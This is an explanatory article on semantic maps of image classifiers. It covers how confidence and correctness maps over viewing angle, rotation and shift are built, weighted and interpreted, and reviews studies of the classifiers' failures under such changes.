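# Semantic maps of image classifiers and their scaling limits

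## What a semantic map is and how one is made

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. Much of the research on semantic maps takes its list from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. The most widely used version has 1,000 object categories and 1,281,167 training images, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). Researchers usually summarise a classifier's performance by its accuracy, the share of held-out photographs it classifies correctly. Accuracy doesn't show the conditions under which errors occur. A classifier that gets 80% of teapots right might miss a fifth of them from any angle, or it might miss all those seen from above and no others.

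A semantic map is a way to look for patterns of that kind. The analyst takes one object, varies one or more properties of the scene that a person could name, such as viewing angle, position, zoom or lighting, and plots how well the classifier does at each setting. Each property varied is called a semantic parameter. The parameter space is the set of all combinations of parameter values within their stated ranges, and its dimension, n, is the number of parameters. The map is a curve when there is one parameter and a heat map when there are two.

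### The function behind the map

For every image the network computes one raw number per class, a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(K)}$ of K classes into positive scores that add up to 1:

$$\text{score}^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(z^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z^{(j)})}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest score. In a semantic map, confidence is the score of the correct class, even when another class scores higher. Elsewhere in the literature, the word often means the score of the predicted class, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The two definitions give the same value when the classifier is right. If a picture of a teapot gets 0.90 for "coffee mug" and 0.05 for "teapot", confidence is 0.05 by the map's definition and 0.90 by the paper's.

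The usual definition of the mapped function comes from Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, whose name for the plots is "Network Semantic Maps":

$$f(\mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{C}_z(\mathbf{R}(\mathbf{S}_z, \mathbf{u})), \qquad 0 \le f(\mathbf{u}) \le 1$$

In this formula, $\mathbf{S}_z$ is an object of class z, such as a 3D model of a teapot. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ holds the parameter values, such as 120° around the object and 30° above it. $\mathbf{R}$ is the renderer, a program that turns the model and those values into an image, and $\mathbf{C}_z$ is the classifier's score for class z on that image. The object, class and classifier stay fixed, and only $\mathbf{u}$ changes. The same formula covers maps made from photographs, where $\mathbf{S}_z$ is a photograph and $\mathbf{R}$ rotates or shifts it.

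The classifier receives only the images of the object that $\mathbf{R}$ produces, so f depends on both the classifier and the renderer. A dip in f may come from a viewpoint that the classifier handles badly, or from a crude rendering that looks odd at that viewpoint.

### Drawing the map

1. Pick an object, and check that the classifier can recognise it at all. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, a software framework for testing vision models on simulated scenes, rendered 3D objects in easy poses on a white background. Their classifier, a small ImageNet network called ResNet-18, got 100% of the baseball images right and 13.4% of the mug images. A map of that mug would show failure nearly everywhere, for reasons that have little to do with the parameters. Hamdi and Ghanem guarded against this by screening: they kept a shape only if its average score over the whole space reached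 0.1. Their maps therefore describe objects that the networks already recognise from somewhere.

2. Choose the parameters and their ranges, and fix everything else. Hamdi and Ghanem varied azimuth, the camera's angle around the object, from 0° to 360°, and elevation, its angle above the horizontal plane, from −10° to 90°. The object stayed in the centre of the picture.

3. Choose the grid resolution. Theirs was one point every 3° in both directions, which comes to about 4,000 points. The count multiplies with each added parameter.

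4. At every grid point, make the image, run the classifier and store the result. With 100 shapes and four networks, Hamdi and Ghanem needed 1.6 million runs. It pays to store the scores of all the classes, because the score of the correct class alone does not always settle whether the prediction was right.

5. Colour each cell by its stored value. In Hamdi and Ghanem's maps blue marks views that the network identifies and red marks views that it does not. Leclerc and colleagues paint accuracy onto the surface of their objects with the opposite convention, red for high and blue for low, so the legend needs a look before the picture does.

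### Confidence and correctness on one small grid

Take a teapot seen from 18 camera positions by a classifier with 1,000 classes. All the numbers in this example are invented. The first table gives the confidence, the score for "teapot":

| Elevation | 0° azimuth | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 30° | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
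| 0° | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The second table holds the same 18 results, marked by whether "teapot" had the highest score of all the classes:

| Elevation | 0° azimuth | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| 30° | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| 0° | right | right | right | right | right | right |

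The confidence map alone does not always show whether a prediction is right. At azimuth 120° and elevation 60°, the score is only 0.38, but the prediction is right because the runner-up class has 0.21. At azimuth 180° and elevation 30°, the score is higher, 0.46, but the prediction is wrong because "coffeepot" has 0.49. The prediction must be right if the score is above 0.5, since the other classes share less than half, and wrong if the score is below 1/K (0.001 here), since some other class must then score above 1/K. Between those limits, the prediction can be right or wrong.

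The correctness map does not show how close each call was. It marks both the near miss at 0.46 and the drop to 0.08 as errors. In the bottom row, it marks both the 0.99 at azimuth 0° and the 0.52 at azimuth 120° as correct, although the 0.52 sits in a sharp dip between two high scores, where an analyst would want a finer grid.

The mapmaker also chooses what counts as a right answer. The strict rule requires the correct class to have the highest score. Benchmarks often report a looser rule, which accepts the correct class anywhere among the five highest scores. ResNet50, one of the networks that Hamdi and Ghanem mapped, has an ImageNet error of 23.85% under the strict rule and 7.13% under the looser one. A correctness map drawn with the looser rule keeps every successful cell from the strict map and may add more.

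Confidence also depends partly on the scale of the logits, which has nothing to do with recognition. This weakness matters most when comparing the maps of two models. Guo and colleagues studied the effect of dividing all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so no cell of a correctness map changes, but the confidences do. In a two-class problem, for example, T = 2 turns a score of 0.97 into 0.85.

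Networks differ a good deal in that scale. Calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence in its predictions and its accuracy. The networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 tended to be overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer ones tended to be underconfident. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.094, mostly from scores that were too low, while the older Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. ConvNeXt could therefore produce a paler map than the Vision Transformer despite being more accurate.

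Rescaling by a fitted temperature cut ConvNeXt's error to 0.016 on those photographs, but it increased the error of another new model, EVA, on heavily corrupted images. Images taken from unusual camera angles also differ from ordinary photographs, so a temperature fitted on ordinary photographs may not put two semantic maps on a common scale.

The problem is extreme in models that combine vision and language. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a confidence of about 0.999 in each of 2,000 answers to questions about images, and 55.6% of the answers were right. These confidences are for the model's own answers rather than a fixed correct class, but a map of them would be a single colour. CLIP and SigLIP, which classify an image by its similarity to written descriptions, have the opposite problem. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization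 for Performance Estimation* (2026) explains that their raw similarities give nearly uniform probabilities until they are rescaled. Correctness is safer to plot when comparing models, but confidence is more useful within one model, where it shows slopes and near misses.

### Choices that change the picture

A map of one teapot may reflect that teapot's odd handle. Averaging over many objects of a class removes such effects, and Hamdi and Ghanem average over ten shapes per class in many of their plots. But averaging also hides differences between objects. A cell with a mean of 0.5 can represent ten cups that each score 0.5, or five that score 1 and five that score 0. If each cup has a low-scoring region at a different angle, the averaged map shows slightly lower scores across many angles instead of a distinct region.

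They also average over several networks to remove what is peculiar to each design and keep what the networks share. The averaged map describes a class or a group of models as a whole, and individual members may behave differently.

Averaging over backgrounds can hide a failure, as an example from Leclerc and colleagues shows. They plotted a classifier's accuracy on a 3D orange against both zoom and background, with each cell averaged over random poses. At twofold zoom the classifier generally did well, but it failed against one sunlit mountain scene. A curve of accuracy against zoom alone, averaged over all backgrounds, would have shown high accuracy at twofold zoom.

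The ranges set the denominator of every percentage. In the invented grid, the classifier is right in 15 of 18 cells, or 83%. Dropping the 60° row, because few people photograph teapots from that angle, raises this to 11 of 12, or 92%, without any change to the classifier.

Grid spacing limits what a map can reveal. The invented grid has no information about azimuth 150°, though plotting software that blends neighbouring colours will still draw a colour there. A square grid with spacing δ can miss a circular patch of failure if the patch's radius is below $\delta/\sqrt{2}$, so a grid with 3° spacing can miss a patch up to roughly 4° across. A coarse grid can therefore miss a semantic trap, which is a small region of failure surrounded by parameter values at which the classifier succeeds.

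Azimuth also wraps around. Azimuths of 0° and 360° give the same view, so a grid that includes both counts that view twice, and a single patch of failure from 350° to 10° appears as two patches at opposite edges of the map. In the invented grid, the columns for 300° and 0° are neighbours. Elevation does not wrap, but at 90° the camera is directly overhead whatever the azimuth, so the whole top row of a map is one camera position. Changing the azimuth there at most rotates the image within its frame.

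### Why the cells are not equal shares of the sphere

That squashed top row is the extreme case of a distortion that affects the whole map. The possible camera positions at a fixed distance from the object form a viewing sphere. *Robust On-Manifold Optimization for Uncooperative Space Relative Navigation with a Single Camera* (2020), a study of how to locate spacecraft from images, uses the standard construction, with the object at the centre and the cameras on the surface all pointing inwards. Azimuth and elevation work like longitude and latitude on a globe. The circles of constant elevation shrink towards the top, but every row of the grid has the same number of cells, so the cells near the top cover much less of the sphere.

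The size of the effect follows from the formula for the area of a spherical cap, which González (2009), in *Measurement of areas on a sphere using Fibonacci and latitude-longitude lattices*, gives as $2\pi R h$ for a cap of height h on a sphere of radius R. The cap above elevation e has height $R(1 - \sin e)$. A band between elevations a and b therefore has an area proportional to $\sin b - \sin a$. For a map from −10° to 90°:

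$$\frac{\sin 90^\circ - \sin 60^\circ}{\sin 90^\circ - \sin(-10^\circ)} = \frac{1 - 0.866}{1 + 0.174} \approx 0.114$$

Views from above 60° fill 30% of the cells but only about 11% of the mapped area, so a plain average over the cells gives them almost three times the influence that their area warrants. The middle of the printed map is at 40°, while half of the mapped area lies below about 24°.

The remedy is a weighted average in which each grid point counts in proportion to the cosine of its elevation $e_i$:

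$$\bar f = \frac{\sum_i \cos(e_i)\, f(\mathbf{u}_i)}{\sum_i \cos(e_i)}$$

Weather forecasters have the same problem with the poles. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global weather models, weights each cell by the difference between the sines of its upper and lower latitudes. For rows of equal height, this equals the cosine weight times a constant. In the invented grid, the rows at 0°, 30° and 60° get cosine weights of 1, 0.87 and 0.5. Weighting raises the mean confidence from 0.70 to 0.76 and the share of right answers from 83% to 87%, because the top row, where both are low, now counts for less.

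Another option is to space the cameras evenly from the start. González recommends the Fibonacci lattice, a spiral of points that each represent almost the same area. When he measured the areas of random caps, the largest typical error was about 40% greater on a cosine-weighted latitude–longitude grid than on a lattice with the same number of points. *Paparazzi* (2023), a study of how models link images to descriptions of viewpoint, spaces its cameras with a Goldberg polyhedron, a near-sphere made mostly of hexagons. Neither layout fills a rectangle on the page, so it is reasonable to keep the ordinary grid for the picture and use weights for the average.

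Area weighting gives the classifier's average performance over camera directions picked at random on the sphere. People do not choose angles at random when they photograph teapots, so an analyst who wants the average over realistic photographs must weight each angle by how often it occurs in them, which cannot be calculated from geometry.

### Average, worst point and shape

People want three things from a map. The first is the weighted average. The second is the worst point, meaning the lowest value of f anywhere in the parameter space. The third is the shape of the whole function, meaning where the failures lie, how large they are and whether they connect.

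Two classifiers can have the same average score over a space but very different worst scores. Suppose one scores 0.9 at every point, and another scores 1 over 90% of the space and 0 over the rest. Both average 0.9, but the first's worst score is 0.9 and the second's is 0. Even together, the average and worst scores don't show how the failures are arranged. The second classifier's failures might form one block of overhead views, or they might be scattered in small regions among views it handles perfectly. Only the block would be easy to describe and to avoid in use.

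A grid also gives some of the three answers more reliably than others. A narrow patch of failure between grid points hardly changes the average. But the lowest value on the grid is only an upper bound on the true minimum, which may lie between the points. In the invented map, the lowest confidence is 0.08, at azimuth 180° and elevation 60°, and a finer grid might find a lower value nearby.

Shape is the most demanding because it concerns every point at once. Hamdi and Ghanem distinguish their interest in regions from earlier work by Shu and colleagues, which searched for individual points that are hard for a network. In the invented correctness map, the three wrong cells touch one another, at azimuth 180° in the top two rows and at 240° in the top row. This suggests one region of failure behind and above the teapot, but because each cell is 60° wide, there could as easily be three separate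 regions.

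## Photographs rotated and shifted on a grid

The easiest semantic maps to produce don't require 3D models. The analyst rotates or shifts photographs by known amounts, which only moves the picture within its own plane. Rotating a photograph of a teapot by 20° looks much like tilting the camera, but no rotation will reveal the back of the teapot. The advantage is that the method works on thousands of real photographs whose correct labels the analyst already has.

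### Curves from single photographs

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) drew an early set of such curves in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Convolutional networks slide small learned filters across the image, so researchers expected them to recognise an object wherever it appeared. Zeiler and Fergus shifted, rescaled and rotated five photographs by varying amounts and plotted the probability that an eight-layer network assigned to the true label of each. The output was stable under vertical shifts and changes of scale, but generally not under rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry, such as an entertainment centre.

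Their paper also contains an early heat map. They slid a grey square over a photograph and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

Five photographs are too few to show how often a curve dips. *Multi-scale Orderless Pooling of Deep Convolutional Activation Features* (2014) followed up by measuring classification accuracy under shifts of up to 40 pixels and rotations of up to 20° in either direction. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) used much smaller steps and found jagged curves. In one of their examples, which used the far deeper network InceptionResNetV2, a negligible sideways shift of the object abruptly lowered the score for the correct class.

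To find out how common this was, they shifted 1,000 random ImageNet photographs by one pixel and counted how often the top prediction changed. When they moved the cropping window, the prediction changed for 5% to 14% of the photographs across several versions of three networks. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it, the prediction changed for 11% to 29%. They did not search for a harmful shift in either case.

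Azulay and Weiss trace the problem partly to subsampling, in which a layer keeps only some positions of its output, such as every second one. For example, if a filter responds only when a dog's eye is exactly at its centre, and the layer keeps only even positions, the layer passes on a response of 1 when the eye is at pixel 40 but 0 when it is at pixel 41. A later step that adds up responses over the whole image cannot recover the dropped response. The subsampling layers in InceptionResNetV2 have a combined factor of 60 in each direction, so the network's design guarantees an unchanged output only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one in 3,600 possible shifts.

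Training could make up for this, because networks see many random crops of each training image. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared networks using a "translation-sensitivity map" and concluded that such augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) mattered more than the number of pooling layers or the size of the filters. But Azulay and Weiss found that it protects networks only on photographs that resemble the training set. In ImageNet, for instance, almost all the Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face. The one-pixel change hardly ever altered the prediction for test photographs that closely resembled training images, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones, even with plain cropping.

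Classifiers built on a network's early layers changed their answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose in later layers. This may partly explain why the eight-layer network of 2013 looked so stable, though with five photographs it could also have been luck.

### A grid over three parameters

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, replaced the curves with a full grid over rotation and two directions of shift. Their transformation moves the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to a new position:

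$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

The angle θ sets the rotation, and δu and δv are the shifts in pixels. With θ = 30°, δu = 24 and δv = 0, the pixel at (100, 0) moves to (110.6, 50). No pixel sits at 110.6, so the program blends the colours of neighbouring pixels, a step called bilinear interpolation. The areas that the movement leaves empty become black.

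The tests rotated images by up to 30° either way and shifted them by up to roughly 10% of the image size. The shift limit was 3 pixels for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet it was 24 pixels. Combining five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles gives 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 versions of every test image, so each image has its own correctness map with 775 cells. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images whose maps contain no failures.

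The table gives the accuracy of a standard network on each data set, first on unmodified images and then under four ways of choosing the transformation:

| Test images | Unmodified | One random transformation | 200 gradient steps | Worst of 10 random | Worst of 775 on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
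| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The networks were ordinary designs of their time and the numbers are dated, but the gap between average and worst-case accuracy is still instructive. When tested with one random transformation per image, which estimates the average over the whole parameter space, the ImageNet network was right 63% of the time. It classified fewer than a third of the photographs correctly under all 775 transformations.

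Testing rotation and shift separately would have missed many of the failures. On MNIST, 89.8% of the images survived every shift without rotation, and 71.0% survived every rotation without shift, so at most 39% failed under one or the other. When rotation and shift were combined, 74% failed. At least 35% of the images therefore survived every shift alone and every rotation alone but failed under some combination of the two.

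Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the angles at which the classifier failed on individual images. These angles often formed several separate ranges, so the classifier could fail at one angle, succeed a little further round and then fail again. It failed in only a few grid cells for most images, but in 20% or more of the cells for a significant fraction.

### Why gradient search missed the failures

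Most runs in a grid search test settings that cause no failure. Gradient search is meant to avoid these runs by following the slope of the loss, which for these networks is $\mathcal{L} = -\log f$, where f is the confidence. The loss surface is the confidence map turned upside down on a logarithmic scale. The loss is 0.69 where the confidence is 0.5 and 4.6 where the confidence is 0.01, so the failures lie on and around the surface's peaks. Because interpolation makes the image change gradually with θ, δu and δv, a program can calculate the slope in each direction. Engstrom and colleagues started at a random setting and took 200 steps uphill, with a step size of 1% of each parameter's range.

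On CIFAR10 and ImageNet, the uphill search did about as much damage as a single random transformation, as the table shows. Plots of the loss over rotation and left–right shift suggest why. The surfaces have many separate peaks, a lot of them low, and the search tends to stop at one near its starting point. The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where there is little slope to guide the search.

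Ten random draws did far better than the gradient search with a twentieth as many runs, because they test ten unrelated settings. But they often miss small failure regions. If an image fails over 20% of the parameter space, ten draws will hit a failure 89% of the time. If it fails over only 1%, they will hit one about 10% of the time. On ImageNet, ten draws missed failures that the grid found in at least 16% of the photographs. The comparison does not include restarting the gradient search from several random settings, which would combine the two methods.

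Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, found gradient search similarly weak against other networks. One CIFAR-10 model trained to resist such transformations scored 88.8% under gradient search and 64.3% on the grid. Gradient search was more useful during training, but only with a penalty for giving different outputs to an image and its transformed copy. With one such penalty, CIFAR-10 networks trained on transformations from gradient search scored 77.8% on the grid, against 75.9% for networks trained on the worst of ten random transformations. Without a penalty, gradient search gave the lower score, 69.7% against 71.2%.

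The rough surface results partly from the choice of parameters. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) used six parameters for stretching, skewing, rotating and shifting the whole image, plus a small separate displacement for every pixel. Their loss surface was much smoother, and gradient search worked well on it. These parameters are little help in drawing a semantic map, since nobody can name what thousands of separate pixel displacements do to a picture. But the result means that the many peaks in the three-parameter space may not appear in every space of image changes.

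### Whether 775 points are enough

Testing on a grid can overestimate worst-case accuracy but not underestimate it, because it misses failures between the grid points. Yang and colleagues checked how much this mattered with a finer grid of 10 values for each of the two shifts and 75 for the angle, or 7,500 transformations per image. If the values are evenly spaced, the gap between neighbouring shifts on CIFAR-10 falls from 1.5 pixels to about 0.7, and the gap between angles from 2° to about 0.8°.

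Accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, depending on how the network was trained. It fell by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.4 to 2.3 on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. For these networks and these small images, 775 grid points in three dimensions therefore give a worst-case accuracy close to what ten times as many would give.

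The check covered only networks trained on the worst of ten random transformations. Such training removes many failures and may also change the shape of those that remain. Among these networks, one trained on a mixture of original and transformed images had more fragmented patterns of failing angles on CIFAR-10 than one trained on transformed images alone. It also lost slightly more accuracy on the finer grid, on all three data sets. A network with ordinary training might lose even more. On CIFAR-10 that hardly matters, because so few images are classified correctly at every point of the coarse grid.

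The grid's spacing could matter a great deal on ImageNet. The five shifts between −24 and 24 pixels are 12 pixels apart, and Azulay and Weiss had found that a shift of a single pixel can change a prediction. The 31% is therefore an upper bound, and tests on images 32 pixels wide are little help in estimating how far below it the true figure lies.

A grid can be fine enough to identify which images have a failure but still too coarse to outline the failing regions. The check doesn't detect this problem because an image counts as failed if any cell fails, so further failures that the finer grid finds in that image don't change the score. A result for three parameters also doesn't show how many points a fourth would need.

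### Black corners and blended pixels

Few classifiers are trained on photographs with black wedges in the corners. Some of the failures might come from the wedges, from the parts of the object that a rotation or shift pushes out of the frame, or from the slight blur that interpolation adds.

To test whether lost content caused the errors, Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each image with black before transforming it, so that nothing left the frame. They also trained the networks on images padded this way. Worst-case accuracy was 6.6% on CIFAR10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is about half the original 31.4%, so lost content cannot be the main cause.

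To test whether the black filling caused the failures, they filled the empty areas with a mirror image of the photograph instead. The standard CIFAR10 network then had a worst-case accuracy of 5.4%, compared with 8.1% with black filling. (Their main results give 2.8% for black filling on a network with the same ordinary accuracy, so these two figures are best compared with each other.) The failures therefore also occur without the black border, at least on CIFAR10, the only data set on which they tested mirror filling.

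The border does matter, though. A network trained on rotated and shifted images with black filling kept 59.9% on the black-filled grid but only 40.6% on the mirrored one, so part of what it had learned was evidently specific to black borders.

Neither test removes interpolation. For shifts, an analyst can avoid both interpolation and artificial borders by moving a cropping window across a larger photograph in whole pixels. Each one-pixel sideways step removes a column of real scenery at one edge and adds another at the opposite edge, while the pixels in between keep their exact values. Shifman and Weiss (2024) used this method in *Lost in Translation* and still found that predictions changed, so the artefact explanation fails for shifts.

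The effect of rotation is harder to isolate. Cropping from the middle of the picture, as in *Multi-scale Orderless Pooling of Deep Convolutional Activation Features*, removes the empty corners that rotation leaves. But any angle that is not a multiple of 90° requires interpolation, and none of these experiments separates the effect of interpolation from the effect of the angle.

### Newer models

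The networks that Shifman and Weiss tested include DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, which learned from far larger collections of images than ImageNet. One of their plots follows DINOv2's probability for "golf ball" across 32 crops of the same photograph, each a little further to the side, and the curve still jumps. They also let an adversary pick the worst shift for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how many kept their original label:

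| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Label unchanged, shift size 1 pixel | Label unchanged, shift size 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 94.4% | 85.7% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% |

A label can stay unchanged and be wrong, so these are not worst-case accuracies. They do suggest that the weakness has shrunk in the better models without disappearing. A large training set was no guarantee either: OpenCLIP was less stable than the much older ResNet50. (OpenCLIP's labels came from comparing each photograph with its nearest labelled neighbours, so the two rows are not strictly alike.)

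Changing the architecture has worked better. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) measured worst-case accuracy over a grid of whole-pixel shifts for XCiT-Small, a transformer (a type of network that has largely replaced convolutional ones). They used cyclic shifts, where pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%. They then rebuilt the network to filter out the fine detail that subsampling distorts, and accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%. This is good evidence for the subsampling explanation, at least for cyclic shifts.

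They compared their design with a rival, adaptive polyphase sampling, which guarantees the same output for every whole-pixel cyclic shift. Its accuracy was therefore 81.3% both with and without those shifts, but it fell to 78.2% on a grid that included half-pixel shifts. A map with one point per pixel would have been perfectly flat and would not have shown the failures between its points.

Recent measurements of rotation's effects come mostly from vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, multiple-choice questions about roughly 14,000 images. Its answer changed in 6.2% of trials with a cyclic shift and 12.2% of trials with a rotation. Each transformation changed the answer at least once for about 17% of the images.

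Many of those changes corrected wrong answers. Shifts made 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. For rotations, the counts were 390 and 262. Larger models in the same study were more accurate but no more stable. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) reports frequent failures in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash under shifts of a few pixels, though newer models have replaced both.

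None of these studies combines rotation and shift in one grid as Engstrom and colleagues did, so they don't show whether a current model would lose more than half of its accuracy on the 775 transformations. Answering questions is also a different task from choosing among 1,000 classes, and a vision-language model can fail in more places. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) gives an example with handwritten characters. A linear classifier given the output of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's image encoder, the part that turns pixels into numbers for the language model, picked the correct angle of rotation out of nine options 83% of the time. The encoder had kept the information about rotation, but the rest of the model failed to use it, and the complete model scored only 50.7% on the paper's rotation task with the same kind of characters.

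## Rendered objects mapped over viewing angle

An analyst can render a 3D model of a teapot from any angle, including from behind and directly above. Two images can differ by 3° of azimuth and nothing else, and anyone with the same files and settings can reproduce them. A photographer who walks around a real teapot slightly changes the distance, lighting and background with every step.

Hamdi and Ghanem posted their maps of rendered objects in 2019 and published them at a computer vision workshop in 2020. They took 100 shapes in ten classes from ShapeNet, a large collection of 3D models, and ran four networks on renders of them: AlexNet, VGG-11, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. All four are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Their designs were published between 2012 and 2016, so the maps describe an early generation of classifiers. All four networks can use the same images, so the study's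 1.6 million runs need only about 400,000 renders.

The simplest map shows one teapot through a full turn in 2° steps. InceptionV3's confidence drops from 100% to almost 0% after a small change of azimuth. People in the laboratory recognised the teapot from every angle. This comparison was informal, but it suggests that the teapot is still recognisable at the angles where the network fails.

For each class, Hamdi and Ghanem also averaged such curves over ten shapes, with the camera fixed 35° above the horizontal. Each network has its own averaged curve, which they call a signature, but the curves of different networks are correlated.

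### Traps in the maps of a chair and a cup

The two-parameter maps contain the semantic traps. Hamdi and Ghanem illustrate them with one chair and one cup, each mapped for all four networks. InceptionV3 is very confident over large areas, but its score falls sharply at some places inside them. The effect is clearer for the chair, which has the more complicated shape.

They conclude that more confident networks tend to have failures inside their confident regions, but they give little evidence for this general claim. They had 400 maps of single shapes, one for each of 100 shapes on each of four networks, but they don't report how many traps these maps contain. The eight maps of the chair and the cup show that traps exist, but not how many shapes have one, how large the traps usually are, or whether InceptionV3 has more of them than the other networks.

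A program could count the traps without new runs if the stored results include the predicted class. It would group neighbouring wrong cells into patches, treating 0° and 360° as the same column, and count each patch surrounded only by correct cells. It would have to leave out any patch that touches the bottom row, at −10°, because the map has no views below that. It could keep patches at the top, since the 90° row is a single camera position and the map also includes the views on its far side. The analyst would also need to set a size limit, because a failure that covers a third of the map is too large to call a trap.

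Counting wrong cells would also avoid the problem of logit scale, which can make the same failure look deeper in one network's confidence map than in another's. Some of the contrast between InceptionV3 and the other networks could come from differences in scale. Scale can't explain away InceptionV3's deepest drops, though, because a confidence of almost 0% is in practice always a failure.

### InceptionV3 against ResNet50

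InceptionV3 is slightly better than ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, with an error of 22.55% against 23.85%, but it did worse on the rendered shapes. Hamdi and Ghanem scored each network by the average share of the map covered by a robust region around a starting view. ResNet50 scored 16.79% and InceptionV3 scored 7.92%. If the result holds, accuracy on photographs is a poor predictor of how well a network handles changes of viewpoint.

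The way shapes were screened complicates the comparison, because the threshold of 0.1 applied only to the ResNet score (presumably ResNet50's, the only ResNet in the study). This ensures that ResNet50 recognises every shape from some angles, but the other three networks may not recognise some of the shapes from any angle.

Such a rule can create a difference between two equally accurate networks. In a hypothetical case, each network recognises 500 of 1,000 candidate shapes, and 300 of those are the same shapes. If the analyst keeps only the 500 that the first network recognises, the first scores 100% and the second scores 60%. Selecting by the second network would reverse the result. The actual threshold was low, so the advantage may have been small, but nobody can calculate its size without the scores of the rejected shapes.

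Comparing InceptionV3 with AlexNet is fairer, because selection by ResNet gave neither a direct advantage. AlexNet's ImageNet error is 43.45%, almost twice InceptionV3's, yet its robustness score was slightly higher, at 8.87% compared with 7.92%. This difference is small and comes from only 100 shapes, so it is weak evidence that InceptionV3 is less robust. The safer conclusion is that InceptionV3's much better accuracy on photographs brought no visible gain on these shapes.

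### Whether shared failures are gaps in ImageNet

Hamdi and Ghanem average semantic maps over networks and shapes, and call the results data semantic maps. The averaged map for cups still has low scores at some angles, and they suggest that ImageNet probably has few photographs of cups from those angles.

A simple model shows what the averaging can remove. Write network m's score at view $\mathbf{u}$ as $g(\mathbf{u}) + e_m(\mathbf{u})$, where g is the part that the networks have in common and $e_m$ is the part peculiar to network m. The average over four networks is

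$$\bar f(\mathbf{u}) = g(\mathbf{u}) + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4} e_m(\mathbf{u})$$

If the parts specific to each network are independent and similar in size, averaging over the four networks halves their typical size and leaves g unchanged. The training photographs influence g, but so does everything else the four networks share.

Some views are ambiguous. From directly overhead, a cup is a ring, perhaps with a stub of handle, and a small saucepan looks much the same. Any classifier would find that view difficult, even if its training set included plenty of overhead photographs. The informal check with people covered the teapot, not the cups, so it doesn't show whether people can recognise the cups at the angles where all the networks do badly.

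The labels may also contribute. ImageNet has separate classes for "cup" and "coffee mug", so a low score for "cup" might mean that the networks score "coffee mug" higher once a handle comes into view, which is hardly a failure to recognise the object. Stored scores for all the classes would show whether this happens.

The four networks also received the same rendered images. If the renderer's shading makes a cup look flat from some angle, all four scores may drop at that angle, and averaging over the networks will preserve the drop. Redrawing the maps with another renderer would test whether the shading is responsible.

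An object's symmetry affects how many holes its map appears to have. A chair with matching left and right sides gives mirror-image views at equal angles to either side of its front. A network that treats mirror images alike will fail at both views or neither, so one weakness produces two holes. These matching holes are not independent evidence about the training set. A bowl looks the same from every azimuth, so one weakness spreads into a band across the whole map. Hamdi and Ghanem attribute the symmetry of their averaged maps to the symmetry of the objects.

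Missing photographs remain a plausible explanation for the holes, since photographers favour certain views, as in ImageNet's near-identical close-ups of Tibetan terriers. One could test this directly by recording the camera angle in each of ImageNet's photographs of cups and checking whether the rare angles match the holes. Another test would be to add photographs from those angles, retrain the networks and see whether the holes fill. Hamdi and Ghanem propose training on the failing regions to make networks more robust, but they did not try it.

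### 3DB's controls and search policies

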